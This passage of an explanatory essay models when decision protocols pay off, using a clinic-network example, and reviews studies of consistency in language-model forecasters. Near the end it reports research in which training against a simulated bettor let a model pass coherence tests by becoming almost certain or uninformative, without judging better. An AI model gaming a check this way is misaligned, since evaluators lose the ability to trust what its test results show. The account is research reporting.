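The break-even count is therefore F divided by the difference between a and the smaller of c and ℓ. The table applies this to the usual million patients, with a million types and a Zipf exponent of 1.

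| Loss per decision (ℓ) | Best policy for rare complaints | Break-even count | Protocols worth writing | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | Think afresh | 100 | 695 | 6.7 million |
| 5 | Tolerate | 250 | 278 | 3.6 million |
| 3 | Tolerate | 500 | 139 | 2.4 million |
| 2 | Tolerate | 1,000 | 69 | 1.7 million |
| 1 or less | Tolerate | None | 0 | 1 million or less |

When ℓ is 5, a planner who assumed that doctors must think through every uncovered case would write 2.5 times as many protocols as necessary.

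The size of ℓ depends partly on other people. Circular preferences do no harm until someone or something leads the agent around the circle, but an opponent who finds the circle can exploit it repeatedly. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 language models on 14 related forecasts about a stock's next-day return. A bettor who knew a model's forecasts could have guaranteed a profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most coherent model and 20 cents against the least coherent. Nobody can place these bets, so the figures are useful for comparing the models but don't estimate what users lose.

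Because a clash involves at least two decisions, ℓ also depends on how the agent handles its other decisions. An answer computed on the spot may be harmless when it is the only one but harmful when there are a hundred. The formula works well for adding one type to a fixed set of policies, but a planner who applied it separately to a thousand types could be badly wrong.

### Rare decisions with high stakes

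Suppose that only 5 of the million patients have a certain complaint, far too few to justify a protocol by frequency alone. Suppose also that a prescription made without much thought has a 2% chance of clashing dangerously with a drug from another clinic, and that each clash does harm equivalent to 50,000 minutes. The expected loss is then 1,000 minutes per patient, which the doctors can avoid by thinking for 11 minutes.

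The number of patients cancels out of this comparison because both c and ℓ apply to each of them. Whether to think at all therefore depends on the stakes, although frequency still helps to decide whether to prepare. With an ℓ of 1,000, even 900 minutes of thought per patient would be better than none. A protocol that took 1,000 minutes to write and 1 minute to follow would then take less total time by the second patient. High stakes can therefore justify preparing even for a very rare type if each case would otherwise take long deliberation.

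Doctors may not know which cases have high stakes. If one patient in 10,000 faces the 50,000-minute harm and the others face none, the average loss is 5 minutes, so tolerating the risk is better than spending 11 minutes on everyone. But if doctors could identify every dangerous case by asking a one-minute question, they would spend only slightly more than 1 minute per patient on average. The question would still be worth asking if it identified only a quarter of them.

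### A circle made of cheapest choices

Choosing the cheapest policy for each type can itself produce incoherence. Suppose the clinics face three questions about back pain: whether to choose injections or exercises, tablets or injections, and tablets or exercises. For most patients, tablets are best and exercises are worst. Eight patients have a kidney disease that reverses this order, making injections worse than exercises by the equivalent of 2 minutes and tablets worse by 30. For these patients, off-the-cuff answers to the first two questions do harm worth 15 minutes on average, and one to the third leaves the patient on tablets.

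| Question | Times it comes up | With a protocol (minutes) | Thinking afresh (minutes) | Off the cuff (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises or injections? | 5,000 | 6,016 | 55,000 | 75,000 |
| Injections or tablets? | 5,000 | 6,224 | 55,000 | 75,000 |
| Tablets or exercises? | 8 | 1,008 | 88 | 240 |

The third question comes up only for the eight patients with kidney disease. The network writes protocols for the first two questions and leaves the third to the doctors. It considers adding an exception for kidney disease to the second protocol, but this would take 300 minutes and prevent harm worth only 224 minutes.

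A patient with kidney disease now moves from exercises to injections under the first protocol, then to tablets under the second. A doctor then thinks the case through and recommends exercises, so the first protocol applies again. Each cycle takes 13 minutes of the doctors' time and does harm equivalent to another 30 minutes. If all eight patients go through 12 cycles, the time and harm total 4,128 minutes.

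The network's estimate that the third question would come up eight times was correct for a single trip. Its own policies produced the other 88 cases. The 300-minute exception would have been well worth writing, because it would have kept these patients on injections, which are almost as good for them as exercises.

The network could also break the circle by making the third answer follow from the first two. Every doctor would then recommend tablets over exercises, and the decisions would be coherent, but all eight patients would stay on their worst treatment. The clash shows only that at least one of the three answers is wrong for these patients, just as the failed sum in the Fibonacci cache shows only that some entry is wrong. Here the fresh answer deserves more trust because it takes the kidney disease into account and the protocols don't. The clinics could ask doctors to report any fresh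 decision that reverses a protocol's recommendation for the same patient.

### What it takes to enforce consistency

Some of the best measurements of coherence come from language models that forecast events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduced ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. It counted a violation when forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. By this standard, the small model GPT-4o-mini failed the check on opposites for 43% of pairs.

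They then built a forecaster that enforces consistency when a question arrives. It generates related questions, gets the model's forecast for each, and replaces the original forecast with one that is consistent with the others. One round isn't always enough. Suppose the model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase of it, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Averaging each of the first two forecasts with the next one moves them to about 55% and 65%, which still disagree. The forecaster can therefore apply the method to its own corrected forecasts, generating further related questions for each related question.

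Using all ten checks takes 49 calls to the model per question, and repeating the method to a depth of r takes 49^r. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o-mini this would cost about 2 cents per question at depth 1 and about $2,500 at depth 4, so they tested only a few of the checks. The table gives results for questions based on news articles. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better in both columns.

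| Check enforced | Average violation over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposites, depth 4 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrases, depth 4 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Opposites and paraphrases, depth 4 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, four rounds | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Enforcing a check made the forecasts more consistent on that check, with violations falling from 43% to 9% for opposites. But violations of other checks increased so much that the forecasts became less coherent overall, as well as less accurate. The most promising result came from the check on expected evidence, which requires a forecast to equal the average of the model's forecasts if a second event does and doesn't happen, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Paleka and colleagues didn't find reliable gains on unenforced checks or in accuracy. They also note that a forecaster who always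 answers 50% would pass the checks on opposites, paraphrases and expected evidence.

A later system does part of this work in advance. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, have one language model write questions related to the original and a second model forecast each one and explain its reasoning. A third, smaller model, which they trained for this task, then reads all the forecasts and explanations and revises each forecast. On questions published after the smaller model's release, this reduced violations by 82–90% and the Brier score by 9.3%.

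The trained model was compared with a simple calculation that moves the original forecasts to the nearest consistent ones. For example, if a candidate has a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5, both become 45%. The calculation removed all the inconsistency but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. Without the written explanations, the trained model did about as well, at 2.7%. Averaging ten separate forecasts for each question lowered the score by 6.6% but left about half of the inconsistency.

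Even with the trained model, the system has to forecast every question in the group at decision time. Yuan and colleagues say that cost and running time prevent them from reconciling large numbers of related forecasts. The system also handles each group separately, so forecasts in different groups can contradict each other.

Coherence takes much less work when related questions arrive together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock into one request instead of 14, the incoherence of the model they tested fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Asking each question five times and averaging helped only a little, because the five answers were identical 95% of the time. But users usually ask their questions in separate conversations, and the model can't compare an answer with one it gave to somebody else. Mentioning something irrelevant, such as that one's phone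 battery was at 70%, also made the forecasts significantly less coherent.

### Will cheaper computing make coherence affordable?

The argument that incoherence is a temporary result of scarce computing power has four premises: the number of checks agents can run grows faster than the number they need, agents use the extra capacity to pursue coherence, this effort makes their decisions coherent, and coherent decisions are better.

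Full coherence may require considering every combination of events, and each additional yes-or-no event can double the number of combinations. Making computing a thousand times cheaper would then pay for only about ten more events. This is the main objection to the claim that computing prices fall faster than checks multiply. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a preprint by Dragonevskiy (2026), bases the argument on an older result that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

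An agent can limit its work by checking only small groups of statements. The number of groups of three grows with the cube of the number of statements, so if computing became a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would cover ten times as many statements. But small checks can miss inconsistencies that involve many statements. Suppose eleven people sit in a ring, and a forecaster is certain that each will vote differently from the neighbour on the left in a yes-or-no vote. Any ten of these forecasts can come true together, but all eleven can't. A bettor who spread a dollar over bets against all eleven forecasts could guarantee a profit of only 9 cents, compared with 33 cents for a ring of three. At least in this example, inconsistencies in larger rings are harder to find but also less profitable to exploit.

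Cheaper computing favors coherence because it lowers F, c and a without lowering the harm that incoherence does. Suppose all three fall to a tenth, to 100, 1.1 and 0.1, while ℓ stays at 5. Thinking afresh then beats tolerance, and the break-even count for a protocol falls from 250 to 100. This change will come first for types of decision with high stakes. Opponents could also use cheaper computing to search for inconsistencies, which could raise ℓ and make thinking afresh better than tolerance for still more types. However, agents may prefer to use the savings to make more decisions or better forecasts, and tolerance remains the best policy for rare types wherever ℓ is still below c.

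There is some evidence that more computing produces coherent decisions. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues in which language models that reasoned longer violated fewer axioms of rational choice. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but later tests by Ajayi and colleagues found substantial incoherence, so the effect of size remains in dispute.

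Dragonevskiy objects that a model may be incoherent because it has learned its task perfectly. Suppose half the people who wrote its training text assert a claim, the other half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts the text correctly might then give the claim a probability of 80% when asked in one style and 20% when asked in the other. Someone could buy a one-dollar bet on the claim from the model at 20 cents, sell it back at 80, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't change this, because both answers correctly predict what people writing in those styles would say.

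Further training can penalize such differences. In Dragonevskiy's small experiments, training against a simulated bettor reduced the profit available from inconsistent answers about a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100, but half of those runs ended with uninformative answers. An added penalty for poor calibration fixed this in a small model, but a larger one became nearly coherent by being almost certain about most claims. The work is a single-author preprint, but it shows how an agent could pass a test of coherence without making better judgments.

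Coherent decisions are not always good ones. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and who is perfectly coherent but would be a terrible adviser. In their tests, more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but that doesn't mean that making a given model more coherent will make it more accurate.

Moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent ones lowers their total squared error, whatever happens, but it can make an individual forecast worse. In the election example, changing 40% and 50% to 45% and 45% lowers the total from 0.61 to 0.505 if the candidate wins by 3 points, from 0.61 to 0.605 if the candidate wins by 6, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if the candidate loses. But if the candidate loses, the forecast for a win by at least 1 point was better at 40% than at 45%. Someone who needed only that forecast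 would have computed the related one as well and received a worse answer.
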